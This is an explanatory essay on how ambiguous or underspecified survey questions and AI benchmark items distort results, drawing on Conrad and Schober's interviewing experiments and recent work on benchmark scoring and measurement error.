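# Ambiguous benchmark items and the missing interviewer: what survey research says about prompts that AI models cannot query

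## Questionnaires without an interviewer and benchmarks without a reply

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. Like a survey questionnaire, it consists of items written in advance, and each item's writer had one meaning in mind, the intended reading. Respondents sometimes interpret an item differently. If an interviewer is present, they can ask what the question means. A person filling in a paper or web form alone cannot ask, and on most benchmarks neither can a model. Survey researchers have spent decades measuring the resulting errors and testing remedies, but how much of what they learned applies to AI is an open question.

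Each month, the US Census Bureau conducts the Current Population Survey, a major source of data on US employment, in about 60,000 households for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Interviewers ask everyone who did some work whether they had "more than one job (or business), including part-time, evening, or weekend work" (wording reproduced in Stinson, 1997, *New data on multiple jobholding available from the CPS*). *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) opens with the case of a respondent who babysits for several families, which could count as one job or several.

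Under the rules in the Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey Interviewing Manual* (2015), a person has one job if they do the same type of work for several employers in an occupation where having several is common. The examples include babysitters, chauffeurs, gardeners, cooks and maids. A respondent on the telephone does not have the manual and could hardly guess the rule. Even the short definition of a multiple jobholder in Stinson includes a wage and salary worker with two or more employers, which on its face describes the babysitter.

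Benchmark prompts can have the same problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 48 tasks for AI agents, models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, so that something in each task is unclear. One task gives the agent a file and asks for a precise count of its lines. A rewritten version asks for a suitable summary instead. An agent could reasonably describe what the file contains, but it would still be graded on the line count. Ordinary benchmarks also contain unclear items, though by accident.

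### How a person answers, and where a misreading enters

Most accounts of how people answer survey questions divide the process into steps. In *The Science of Asking Questions*, Schaeffer and Presser (2003) list the steps as understanding the question, retrieving or constructing an answer, and reporting it in the format the survey requires. Abraham and Amaya, writing about the Current Population Survey's job questions, use a common four-step version that separates recall from the inference and estimation that follow it.

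The babysitter goes through all four. She decides what "job" means. She recalls working for one family on Tuesday, another on Thursday and a third on Saturday night. She judges which of these count and adds them up. Then she answers yes or no. If she counted each family as a separate job, her "yes" is wrong by the official definition even when her memory and arithmetic are correct, and the recorded answer doesn't show the mistake.

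According to Schaeffer and Presser, respondents interpret a question by considering its words, why somebody is asking it, and what would count as an acceptable answer. In doing so, they widen or narrow the concepts in the question. Someone asked about health practitioners may think only of physicians, because physicians come to mind first. Someone who has just rated their marriage and is then asked to rate their life as a whole may leave the marriage out, because people in conversation ordinarily assume that someone asking a new question wants new information.

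An error in one step can also affect later steps. A respondent who takes "health practitioner" to mean only "physician" will not search their memory for a visit to a nurse practitioner, so the misunderstanding later looks like a memory error. The Census Bureau also warns its interviewers that people may answer "I don't know" to avoid admitting that they did not understand.

### With and without an interviewer

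In an interviewer-led survey, a trained person reads the questions aloud and records the answers. In a self-administered questionnaire, the respondent answers the questions without an interviewer. *Self-Administered Surveys* (De Jong, 2016) includes mail, web and automated telephone surveys in this group.

Without an interviewer, nobody can help respondents with a question they find hard to understand, so Bryman's textbook chapter *Self-completion questionnaires* (2012) particularly stresses clear and unambiguous wording. Nobody can ask respondents to expand on a vague answer either. But interviewers also introduce errors. They may vary the wording or order of the questions, and respondents may shade embarrassing answers when a stranger is listening. De Jong points out that removing the interviewer can improve a survey's quality.

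The Current Population Survey's response rate has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s, in percent, over 15 years, and the two agencies that run the survey are adapting a questionnaire written for interviewers so that people can complete it online. In its report to Congress, *Modernizing the Current Population Survey*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) warns of a substantial risk that people will answer differently on a screen. Readers of the statistics could not then tell a real rise in unemployment from a change in how people understood the questions. The bureau therefore wants to run the web version alongside the official survey for about 18 months first. One reason for caution is that some of the questions are complex enough that an interviewer has to probe carefully to get a complete answer, according to the abstract of *Cognitive Testing for an Internet Self-Response Mode of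 the Current Population Survey* (2025).

### Two schools of interviewing

Even with an interviewer on the line, survey researchers disagree about what that interviewer may say to the babysitter.

In strictly standardized interviewing, every respondent hears the same words and the interviewer never explains them. Instead, the interviewer repeats the question or uses a neutral probe, a follow-up that doesn't hint at the answer, such as asking the respondent to say a little more. The Census Bureau's written instructions likewise require interviewers to ask each question exactly as worded, repeat it if the respondent misunderstands, and only then probe. These rules are meant to keep answers comparable. If each interviewer led respondents in their own way, respondents would in effect be answering different questions.

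In conversational interviewing, the interviewer also reads the question as worded, but then says whatever is needed to explain its intended meaning. The babysitter would learn that the survey counts work for several families as one job, and would answer accordingly.

Conrad and Schober trace the disagreement to two views of meaning. One school holds that the meaning is in the words, so it standardizes the wording to ask everyone the same question. The other holds that people can be confident they understand each other only if they can talk until both believe they mean the same thing. This school standardizes how respondents interpret the question, because on its view two people given identical words may answer different questions.

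The two schools also judge success by different measures. The standardized school treats low interviewer variance as an important sign of quality, meaning that the answers do not depend on which interviewer called. The conversational school looks at how well the answers fit the survey designers' definitions. A survey can do perfectly on the first measure and still fail on the second. If every babysitter in the country misread the job question in the same way, no matter who called, interviewer variance would be zero and all their answers would be wrong.

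Both schools rely on pretesting, which means trying questions on a few people before use to find the ones they misread. Standardized interviewing depends on it more, because any misunderstanding the pretest misses stays in the survey. The other school expects pretests to miss some because, as Conrad and Schober explain, the respondent has to fit the words "more than one job" to her own circumstances, and no single wording can make it obvious to everybody how to do that.

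Few survey organizations practise either method in its pure form. Conrad and Schober found that two sets of Current Population Survey training materials from the 1990s gave interviewers conflicting instructions: one was to repeat the question and probe neutrally, the other to clear up misunderstandings before going on. The survey's earnings questions still use a compromise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, "usual" earnings are whatever the respondent understands by "usual", unless the respondent asks, in which case the interviewer defines it as more than half the weeks worked in the past four or five months. This helps the people who ask, but two workers with identical pay records may answer under different definitions because only one of them asked. Strict standardizers object to optional explanations for this reason.

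### How a benchmark item runs

A benchmark author writes a prompt and a key. The key is a reference answer, a hidden set of tests or a scoring rubric against which the answer is graded. A program called the harness gives the model the prompt and any tools the task needs, and records what the model does. The model normally gets one attempt. A grading program then checks the result, for instance by matching a multiple-choice letter or running hidden tests on code. Free-text answers are harder to grade this way because a right answer can be worded in many ways, so benchmark authors often use a second language model as the judge. The score is usually the share of items the model got right.

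No one answers the model's questions during this procedure. If the model asks a clarifying question to settle which reading the author intended, the grader has only that question to grade. In *AM-Bench*, each agent run has a limit of 300 seconds, and afterwards an evaluator inspects the files the agent produced and the log of its actions. Requests for clarification get no reply. Huang and colleagues accept that waiting for a necessary clarification can be appropriate, but the task still counts as incomplete.

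Some benchmarks let the tested model ask questions. A simulated user usually answers them. This is a program, most often a language model, that has the full specification. There is no settled convention about when to provide a simulated user, and AI evaluation has few settled conventions in general. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance (comments closed in March 2026), the US standards institute NIST described consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

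Benchmarks usually take strictly standardized interviewing further than any interviewer does. Every model receives the same words, without even a neutral probe. The justification is also the same, that scores would no longer be comparable if one model got an explanation and another did not. Like a fixed interview question, a fixed prompt can produce highly repeatable results whether or not models interpret it as its author intended.

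### Unclear items and wrong keys

When a capable model gets an item wrong, the fault may lie in the item, and it matters what kind of fault it is.

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings. Choi and Pak (2005), in *A Catalog of Biases in Questionnaires*, give the example "Is your work made more difficult because you are expecting a baby?" A woman may answer "no" because she is not pregnant or because pregnancy has not made her work harder. A prompt that asks for a suitable summary of a file is ambiguous in the same sense.

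An item has missing information when its grading applies a requirement that the item doesn't state. In one version of a scheduling task from *AM-Bench*, the request omits the rule about which material the agent must not access, but the evaluator still checks for violations. The term "underspecification" covers both ambiguity and missing information.

A wrong key is a mistake in the reference answer to a clear item, as when an item asks for 7 times 8 and the key is 54. The item is already clear, so a clarifying question would not help, and the key has to be corrected.

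Reviewers may disagree about whether an item is ambiguous or its key is wrong when the key depends on a reading that almost no competent person would arrive at. Missing information can also be mistaken for ambiguity, since people may guess differently about what a request wants if it leaves out the deliverable. In practice, reviewers can classify the problem by what would repair the item. An ambiguous item needs a choice between readings, an incomplete item needs an added requirement, and an item with a wrong key needs a new key.

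### The comparison and its limits

| Survey | Benchmark | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Question author: the agency's survey designers | Item author: whoever wrote or adapted the task | The survey designer does not know the respondent's answer; the item author normally does |
| Respondent: a member of the household | The tested model | The respondent reports on a life; the model solves a problem |
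| Interviewer: reads the question and may or may not explain it | Usually nobody; the harness only delivers the prompt. Sometimes a simulated user | A simulated user may know the solution as well as the meaning |
| Official definition: for example, what counts as a "job" | The intended reading, which the key assumes | The definition is separate from anyone's answer; a key often contains both |

A model given a fixed prompt may be in the same position as a person filling in a form, but this comparison needs testing. Evidence that people misread questions, and that explanations help them, does not show that models misread the same kinds of question or that the same remedies work for them.

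The largest difference between surveys and benchmarks is who holds the answer. A survey agency does not know how many jobs people have and normally has no record to check the babysitter's reply against, so her misreading enters the statistics unnoticed. A benchmark author already has the answer, so a misreading is immediately marked as a failed item, though the score doesn't show whether the cause was misreading or lack of skill. An interviewer who explains what counts as a job cannot give away how many jobs the respondent has, because the interviewer does not know, but a simulated user that holds the solution can give away part of it while explaining the task.

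Survey designers also have to write one wording for tens of thousands of people, whose circumstances they mostly cannot foresee. A benchmark author usually writes both the question and the situation it applies to. The conversational school argues that better wording alone is not enough, because no wording fits everyone's circumstances. That argument is weaker for benchmarks, so careful rewriting might resolve more ambiguity in them than it does in surveys.

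Repeating a question is easier with models than with people. The Current Population Survey interviews a household eight times, in four consecutive months and the same four months a year later, but between interviews people's work may change, and they may remember their earlier answers. A researcher can run a model on an identical item as often as the budget allows, with no memory carried over between runs. Huang and colleagues ran every combination of task version, model and harness three times. They note that passing one run in three on every task gives the same average as passing all three runs on a third of the tasks, so the pattern across repeats contains information that the average leaves out. A model that switches between two readings of a task may pass some runs and fail others, but one that always uses the wrong reading will fail every time, and its scores will look the same as those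 of a model that cannot do the task.

Finally, a model may have seen the item in training, since benchmark questions and their answers circulate online. A model that has memorized the key can give the expected answer even when the prompt's wording does not support it, which makes the item look clearer than it is. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a testing program that keeps its test data away from models until the evaluation. This makes memorization a less likely explanation for a right answer, but it does not remove any ambiguity from the items.

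## How often people misread survey questions that nobody explains

To measure how often people misread a question, researchers need to know the correct answers, and survey agencies normally don't. Michael Schober, a psychologist at the New School for Social Research, and Frederick Conrad, then a research psychologist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, solved this problem in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. They had people answer real government survey questions about fictional lives. Because they wrote the facts themselves and used the agencies' definitions to decide how to count them, every question had one right answer.

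### End tables and floor lamps

*Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) describes the method in detail and adds further conditions to the 1997 data. Professional interviewers at a Census Bureau telephone facility in Maryland called paid volunteers in a laboratory in Washington. Each volunteer answered 12 questions from government surveys, four each about employment, housing and purchases. The agencies had already pretested all the questions, some extensively. The volunteers based their answers on floor plans, descriptions of people's work and shop receipts, none of which the interviewers saw.

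For each question, the researchers prepared two kinds of case. In a straightforward mapping, the facts clearly fit the words of the question. In a complicated mapping, a reader who lacks the official definition cannot be sure whether they do. One question asked whether a person had bought household furniture. The straightforward case was a receipt for an end table at $149.99, and the complicated case was a receipt from the same shop, at the same price, for a floor lamp. The official definition excludes lamps, so the right answer for the lamp is "no". The babysitting example also had two versions, one in which Pat sits for one family all week and one in which Pat sits for different families on different days.

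Each volunteer got six straightforward and six complicated cases. The researchers varied which questions had which kind of case, so the same question came with an easy case for one person and a hard one for another. The volunteers had all the facts in front of them, so forgetting can't explain a wrong answer. The question is worded the same way for the end table and the lamp, so any drop in accuracy between them must come from how well the wording fits the case.

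On straightforward cases, people were nearly always right under both strict standardization, where the interviewer explained nothing, and conversational interviewing, where the interviewer could explain freely. On complicated cases, they were right 28% of the time under strict standardization and 87% of the time under conversational interviewing, according to Conrad and Schober's *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*. *How Interviewers’ Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, also by Conrad and Schober, gives the lower figure from the same experiment as 27%. The abstract of the 1997 paper, which Conrad reprints in *Conversational Interviewing*, describes a gain of "almost 60%", meaning percentage points.

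Many of the questions were yes-or-no, and guessing would have been right half the time on those. A score of 28% therefore suggests that most people had settled on a sensible everyday reading that differed from the agency's, rather than guessing. Lack of schooling is an unlikely explanation, since respondents across all conditions averaged almost 16 years of education.

The researchers made half the cases complicated by building them from the clauses in each definition that say what to include and exclude. Agencies write such clauses for situations where everyday usage leaves room for doubt. The experiment measured how well people answer in those situations, not how often they arise, so the 28% does not mean that people misread government surveys 72% of the time.

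Interviewers in most survey organizations also follow standardization less strictly than those in a laboratory. Schober and colleagues therefore asked 11 other interviewers from the same facility to work as they ordinarily did, with 21 respondents and the same questions and scenarios. Respondents were right on 98% of straightforward cases and 36% of complicated ones, close to the results under strict standardization. These interviewers departed from the strict rules in about a fifth of the exchanges, usually by asking a follow-up question that hinted at the definition. When they departed from the rules on a complicated case, accuracy was 79%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the interviewers chose when to depart from the rules and the sample was small.

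### The same method in people's homes

In a field study published in 2000, Conrad and Schober tested whether complicated cases matter outside the laboratory. Interviewers from the research firm Westat telephoned 227 people from a national sample for two interviews, about a week apart, with a different interviewer each time. They asked five questions about housing and five about purchases. The first interview was strictly standardized for everyone. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 118 people to another standardized interview and 109 to a conversational one.

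One woman told the standardized interviewer that five people lived in her home, then hesitated over a sister in college who lived there during the summer. The interviewer asked how many she would say lived there, and she stayed with five. In the second interview she again began with five, but this time the interviewer explained that the count leaves out guests and people living away on business, in the armed forces or at school. She then changed her answer to four.

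Neither her household nor her memory of it had changed between the two calls. Five is a fair answer by everyday standards, but the official definition excludes a student who is living away, even one who would normally give the house as her legal address. The standardized interviewer had heard enough to correct the count, but the rules didn't allow the interviewer to use that information.

Conrad and Schober had no records or direct observations to check such answers against, so they used two indirect measures. One was how often people changed their answers between interviews. Somebody who misreads a question in one standardized interview will probably misread it the same way in the next and repeat the answer, but if the second interviewer can explain the question, some people should correct their answers. People changed 21.8% of their answers when the second interview was conversational and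 11.0% when it was standardized, and the conversational rate was higher on all ten questions.

The 11.0% is a normal level of change for government surveys that interview people again, and it probably reflects ordinary errors of memory and reporting. The extra change is harder to interpret by itself, because using two different procedures could produce more changes than repeating one, even if nobody understood the questions any better.

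The researchers therefore also checked what people were counting. Whenever someone answered "yes" to a purchase question, the interviewer asked what they had bought, and the researchers compared each purchase with the official definition. In the first interview, 57% of the purchases fit the definition. In the second, the share was again 57% in standardized interviews but 95% in conversational ones. The two groups had nearly the same share in the first interview, so the gap did not arise because the conversational group already shared the agency's definitions.

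Checking whether answers fit the definitions also has limits. People listed purchases only after answering "yes", so there was nothing to check after a mistaken "no". A person could also correct one misconception, keep another and still give the wrong answer.

The evidence that explanations improved understanding is that the two measures agree. When people switched to "yes" in conversational interviews, 90% of the purchases they newly reported fit the definition. When they switched to "no", only 21% of the purchases they dropped had fit it. The explanations therefore moved people toward the official meaning. In repeated standardized interviews the figures were 47% and 52%, so those changes had no clear direction.

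The conversational interviewers told people at the start that official definitions might differ from their own ideas, and encouraged them to ask questions. The study cannot separate the effect of that warning from the effect of the explanations. The interviewers also wrote down the purchases, knew the definitions and could discuss with respondents whether an item belonged on the list. Their training would tend to produce lists that fit the definitions, so the 95% may somewhat overstate how well respondents themselves understood them.

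### How common complicated cases are

In the field study, the two rates of change differed by about 11% of answers. Conrad and Schober, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, treat this difference as a rough estimate of how often people's real circumstances resembled the complicated scenarios that lead to misreadings.

Misreading itself is probably more common than that, because people can misread a question and still answer it correctly. In the standardized interviews, 43% of the purchases people listed did not fit the definitions, but many of these mistakes would not have changed the recorded answer. For example, a household that bought a sofa and a lamp should answer "yes" to the furniture question whether or not lamps count as furniture.

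Conrad and Schober also sorted the misunderstandings by which part of the definition people had missed. Their count includes purchases that fit the definition but that a person mentioned in only one of the two interviews, so people may have simply forgotten some of them in the other interview.

| Question about | What the official definition covers | Where the misunderstandings fell |
|---|---|---|
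| Moving expenses | Fees paid to professional movers | 130 of 139 concerned two parts of the definition, mostly because people counted their own travel costs or a rented truck |
| Whiskey or other liquors for home use | Spirits, without beer or wine | 101 of 120 concerned beer or wine |
| Telephones and accessories | Equipment, without telephone service | 81 of 213 concerned payments for service |
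| Inside home maintenance or repair | Indoor work that the household paid someone else to do | Spread over 15 of the definition's 17 parts |
| Household furniture | A list of items to include and another to exclude | Spread over 23 of the definition's 26 parts |

A researcher who interviewed a few dozen people would notice the pattern in the mistakes on the moving question. The mistakes on the furniture question are scattered, and the next respondent may well make one that nobody has seen yet.

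### Why familiar words cause trouble

These questions use familiar words, but respondents have trouble deciding whether a word covers their case, as with the babysitter and her "job". Schober and colleagues give the example of a question about car tyres. Someone who bought tyres for a sedan will answer it correctly without help, but someone who bought them for a pick-up truck has to decide whether truck tyres count, and may not decide as the survey's designers did.

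Respondents also have a reason not to suspect that they have misunderstood a question. Drawing on earlier work by Herbert Clark and Schober, Conrad and Schober argue that people presume the words of a question were chosen for them to understand. A researcher has approached them individually and is asking about their own lives in everyday language, so it would be odd for them to suppose that "bedroom" had a technical meaning. The housing survey's definition, however, includes a bedroom now used as an office and excludes a den where somebody sleeps every night. Respondents also lose nothing by misunderstanding, since the error is a problem only for the researcher.

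The presumption helps to explain why respondents seldom ask for clarification. The woman with the sister in college noticed that her case was doubtful, but a person who counts a lamp as furniture without hesitating has no reason to ask, and the interviewer hears only a confident "yes".

Standardized interviewing can strengthen respondents' presumption that they understand a question as intended, even when they hesitate. In one recorded interview, a respondent who was asked about doing work for pay in the previous week explained that school was out but the pay was still coming in. The interviewer left the decision to the respondent and took the reply as a "yes", although the correct answer under the survey's definition was "no". Conrad and Schober argue that such "neutral" probes are not really neutral, because an interviewer who repeats the question or asks for the respondent's own interpretation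 implies that this interpretation is the intended one.

A survey agency could avoid some of the trouble by using definitions closer to everyday usage, but people do not agree on everyday usage. Conrad and Schober cite William Belson's 1981 work, among other studies, as finding that ideas about ordinary survey concepts vary between people, and in the same person from one occasion to another. Agencies also have reasons for definitions that seem strange to outsiders. People do not normally think about how many rooms a home has besides bedrooms and bathrooms, but that number affects rents, and the housing survey is used to calculate the consumer price index.

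### Earlier evidence from transcripts and reworded questions

Before these experiments, the main evidence against strict standardization came from recordings of interviews. Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, write that the survey interview "relies on, but also suppresses, crucial elements of ordinary conversation". Schegloff (2002), in *Survey Interviews as Talk-in-Interaction*, reproduces and discusses two of their transcripts.

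In one interview Schegloff discusses, a woman is asked whether her family's combined income over the past year was more or less than $20,000. She says it was more. The interviewer then reads out the official list of what to include, from wages and social security to dividends and farm income, and she has to answer again: "More. It was more income." Hearing the definition late made no difference in her case, but a family near the threshold might have needed it before answering. Schegloff points out that her longer second reply shows she treated the continuation as a sign that the interviewer might not have understood her.

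In the other transcript, an interviewer asks a doctor whether he is similar to other doctors or different, and he replies that he is pretty similar to most of them. He then says that most doctors rely on drugs and surgery, while a small group takes a more holistic approach, and that he is more like the small group. An interviewer who moved on after the first reply would have recorded the opposite of his considered answer. Suchman and Jordan use the case to show what surveys can lose when interviewers cut off elaboration. Schegloff, however, guesses that the interviewer paused after the first reply. In conversation, people often take a pause as a sign of disagreement and begin to back down. If Schegloff is right, the interviewer's silence helped cause the reversal, and it is unclear which answer the survey should keep.

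Transcripts like these show how a misunderstanding develops, but not how often it happens or, without an official definition, which reading is correct. A 1992 study came closer to measuring how much misreadings affect survey results. Researchers pretested seven questions from national health surveys that turned out to contain poorly defined terms, then revised them to clarify the terms. The revised questions produced significantly different estimates. If misreadings had cancelled out across the population, clarifying the terms would have barely changed the estimates. The study also showed that better wording can remove some of the error without an interviewer's help, which is a point in favour of standardization.

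### The case for leaving questions unexplained

Defenders of strict standardization accept that people sometimes misunderstand questions, but they want comparable answers and worry that interviewers who are free to explain may mislead respondents with wrong explanations. Conrad and Schober attribute that worry chiefly to Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione's 1990 book on standardized interviewing. Fixed wording also saves time and money.

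The other half of the argument is that pretesting, of the kind Mary Grace Kovar and Patricia Royston recommended in 1990, should already have corrected the major problems, so a question that still needs explaining on the telephone was not ready for use.

Later evidence has mostly gone against the worry that interviewers' explanations would mislead people, though the worry was reasonable. Interviewers in both of Conrad and Schober's studies usually explained the definitions correctly. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) reports a later national face-to-face experiment in which conversational interviewing improved answers without a substantial or frequent increase in the differences between interviewers.

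The argument from pretesting is stronger, though it works better for some questions than for others. All the questions in both studies had been pretested, and people still misread them. A standardizer can reply that the pretests were not good enough. This is plausible for the moving question, since a few added words would exclude the travel costs and truck rentals behind most of the mistakes. But to prevent every mistake on the furniture question, the wording would have to contain most of the definition. Schober and colleagues add that some questions, such as "Last week, did you do any work for pay?", leave little to simplify.

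Conrad and Schober counted words to check whether they had picked the agencies' worst definitions, as a standardizer might also suspect. The definitions in their field study were only slightly longer than the average for the surveys they came from, and the purchase definitions were shorter than those in the Current Population Survey. Length is a crude test, since a short definition can still be counterintuitive, but these comparisons give no sign that the questions were unusual.

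Another criticism of the theory behind conversational interviewing is that, if people can be sure of a meaning only after discussing it, they would seem to have to renegotiate every word each time they use it, which is absurd. Schober and colleagues reply that, in their own results, people understood the questions well without discussion when the cases were straightforward. Discussion is therefore needed only when someone's circumstances are far from the examples the designers had in mind.

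That answer supports much of the standardizers' case. If nearly everyone's circumstances are ordinary, fixed wording is accurate and inexpensive, and explanations mostly lengthen the interview. The practical disagreement is about how often complicated cases occur, and the experiments settle this for only a few questions. The field study covered housing and purchases but not employment, so it doesn't show how many real babysitters misreport their jobs. Its participants had agreed to two recorded interviews, each lasting only minutes, and may have been more patient than the general public.

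The field study also had no outside records to check answers against. Conrad and Schober describe a 1997 study by Dykema, Lepkowski and Blixt that compared answers with health records. Answers to a question about doctor visits matched the records better when interviewers substantially changed the wording. Conrad and Schober infer that the changes must have clarified the question, although they do not know what the interviewers said.

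Both main studies concern verifiable facts and behaviour. Conrad and Schober did not extend their conclusions to opinion questions, where explaining a word such as "abortion" might influence the answer and respondents may have no settled opinion to report accurately. Later work has found that conversational interviewing improves understanding of opinion questions about as much as it does for factual ones, but it is still difficult to say what counts as a correct answer to an opinion question.

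### Errors in unusual cases

People misread questions mostly when their circumstances are complicated, so a question can work well overall and still fail badly for some of the people who answer it. Suppose that one case in ten is complicated, and that people get 98% of straightforward cases and 28% of complicated ones right, roughly as in the laboratory. Overall accuracy would be 91%, but about four-fifths of the errors would come from the complicated cases.

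A small pretest could easily miss the problem. If each tester has a one in ten chance of having an unusual case, a group of ten will include no unusual cases about a third of the time. All ten testers would then answer correctly and report that the question was clear.

People write and review AI benchmarks, so this part of the survey evidence applies to benchmarks whether or not it also applies to models. A writer has a typical case in mind, and a reviewer will probably think of a similar one. In a benchmark, the counterpart of a respondent's circumstances is the material that comes with the instruction, such as a file, a table or a body of code. A request to count the lines in a file is clear for most files. But if the last line has no line break at the end, or if some lines are blank, two competent programmers may get different totals, and the answer key contains only one of them. A reviewer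 who doesn't open the file can't notice the problem. To find such items, reviewers have to work through the task on the actual material and try the same wording on awkward cases.

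## How an unresolved reading changes a score

If the answer key for a line-counting item includes blank lines, a model that skips them gets no credit, even if it counts the other lines correctly. How much such items distort a benchmark depends on how often the model adopts the intended reading, how well it does the task, and which answers the grader accepts.

### One item

For each reasonable reading r of an item, let p(r) be the chance that the model adopts it, a(r) the chance that the model then does the task correctly, and g(r) the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer under that reading. The expected score, meaning the model's average over many attempts, is the sum over all the readings:

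expected score = Σ p(r) × a(r) × g(r)

Suppose the model includes blank lines 60% of the time and counts correctly 95% of the time under either reading. A strict key makes g equal to 1 for the intended reading and 0 for the other, so the expected score is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Anyone who saw only that number would conclude the model is bad at counting. A grader that accepted either total would give the same model a score of 0.95.

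The formula ignores lucky guesses and assumes that the grader rejects wrong answers. It allows for two readings that lead to the same answer. If the file has no blank lines, both ways of counting match the key and the ambiguity doesn't affect the score, as with the household that bought both a sofa and a lamp. The formula also covers items with missing information, where p is the chance that the model happens to meet the unstated requirement.

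Models seem to divide their attempts between readings less evenly than 60 to 40. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) gave six open-weight models tasks with several valid solutions and found that repeated samples concentrated heavily on one default, although a model could usually produce a rarer solution when cued towards it. Those tasks were not ambiguous, but *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with ambiguous sentences. It collected 50 translations of each sentence from each model, and in some of its examples most models leaned strongly towards one interpretation after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. So on many items p for the intended reading is probably close to 0 or 1, and repeated runs will mostly produce the same reading.

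### A whole benchmark

The formula becomes simpler for a whole benchmark with a strict key. Let q be the share of items that are ambiguous. Let a be the model's ability, the share of items it gets right when it has the intended reading, and assume that this is the same for clear and ambiguous items. Let m be the match rate, the share of ambiguous items on which the model adopts the intended reading. The clear items contribute (1 − q)a to the score. The ambiguous ones contribute q·m·a, because the model has to find the reading and then do the task. So:

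score = (1 − q)a + q·m·a

With no ambiguous items the score would be a, so the loss is q(1 − m)a.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 items, 20 of them ambiguous. Model A is more able than Model B, but Model B more often reads the ambiguous items as their author intended.

| | Ability | Match rate | Points from 80 clear items | Points from 20 ambiguous items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 72 | 9 | 81 |
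| Model B | 0.85 | 0.9 | 68 | 15.3 | 83.3 |
| A perfect model | 1.00 | 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Model A, having memorized the intended readings | 0.90 | 1.0 | 72 | 18 | 90 |

The weaker model, B, ranks first because ambiguity lowers A's score by nine points and B's by only 1.7, a difference larger than A's five-point advantage in ability. With these match rates, the ranking flips once about 14 of the 100 items are ambiguous. With only ten, A would still lead, by 85.5 to 84.2.

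The perfect model makes no mistakes in the work itself but still cannot score above 90. Someone who didn't know about the ambiguous items might think the last ten points were the hardest part of the benchmark. In the last row, Model A has learned the intended readings from copies of the items in its training data. Its score rises from 81 to 90, although it has become no better at the tasks.

The loss also matters more as models improve. A model with an ability of 0.5 and a match rate of 0.5 would score 45 on this benchmark, and misreadings would account for only five of the 55 points it missed. With the same match rate and an ability of 0.98, it would score 88.2, and misreadings would account for 9.8 of the 11.8 missing points. An ambiguous item that hardly mattered when models failed most of the benchmark can become one of the few on which their results still differ.

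The score alone cannot show which of these things happened. A score of 81 fits both an ability of 0.90 with a match rate of 0.5 and an ability of 0.81 with a match rate of 1. Someone who knows q but not m can only put limits on the ability.

Working out what people mean is itself a skill, and for some purposes B deserves its lead because it is better at it. An assistant that guesses its users' intentions well is more useful, and a benchmark of that skill should reward it. But the score on a counting or coding benchmark is reported as a measure of counting or coding. And where competent people would split between two readings, a high match rate may reflect familiarity with the item writers' habits more than any general understanding of people.

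### More data and the wrong answer

Survey statisticians divide error into bias, which is roughly systematic error, and variance, which is roughly random error (Bit by Bit, *The total survey error framework*). If an agency could repeat the same survey 1,000 times, bias would be the difference between the average result and the true value, and variance would be the spread of the results.

The woman in Conrad and Schober's field study who counted her sister at college misread the question in a way that biases a survey when other respondents do the same. Suppose 80 of 1,000 surveyed households make her mistake, each counting one student who lives away. The average household size comes out 0.08 too high. In a survey of 100,000 households, about 8,000 would make the mistake and the average would still be 0.08 too high.

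The larger survey can be more misleading. Suppose household size has a true average of 2.5 people and a standard deviation of 1.4. With 1,000 households, the survey would typically report 2.58, give or take 0.09, a range that includes the true average. With 100,000 households, the margin shrinks to about 0.01, so the agency would report a range of 2.57 to 2.59, which excludes the true average.

On 100 items, the margin of error on the difference between the two models' scores is about ten points, so a careful tester would treat scores of 81 and 83.3 as a tie. On 10,000 items written in the same way, the margin falls to about one point, and the tester would confidently conclude that the wrong model is better.

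Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, demonstrated this kind of failure on real data, using a framework called "total evaluation error" after its counterpart in survey research. Language models acting as judges scored 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Messing computed the usual 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording of its instructions. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the average for that judge and wording.

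The "true value" in this test was an average over three judges and five wordings, so it includes any mistake they all share. Messing states that the framework measures reliability, not whether the judges are right. The demonstrations did not include ambiguous tasks that call for open-ended reasoning. They show how an error common to every item remains in a larger sample, but they do not measure how much of that error comes from ambiguity.

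Repeating the same prompt helps even less than adding items. Reruns measure only the randomness in a model's output, not the effect of phrasing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about scoring instructions. Some benchmarks still base their error bars on reruns alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, the published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also allowed for differences between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

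### Ambiguity and sensitivity to rewording

A model's answers can also change when an item is reworded but keeps the same meaning. This sensitivity to rewording is a different problem from ambiguity, but both make scores depend on the item writer's choice of wording.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, measured this effect in a task where language models label texts for researchers. They described two clothing businesses, one selling eco-friendly children's wear by subscription and the other selling sustainable basics to millennials, and asked the model to judge from an investor's point of view which was more likely to succeed. They worded the question in five ways meant to be equivalent, ran each version 20 times and compared the probabilities the model gave to each business.

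Moving the phrase about the investor to the end of the sentence shifted the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points, depending on the wording used for comparison. Asking which business had "the greater likelihood of success" shifted them by 16.5 points from the original. Replacing "likely" with "probable" shifted them by 3.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

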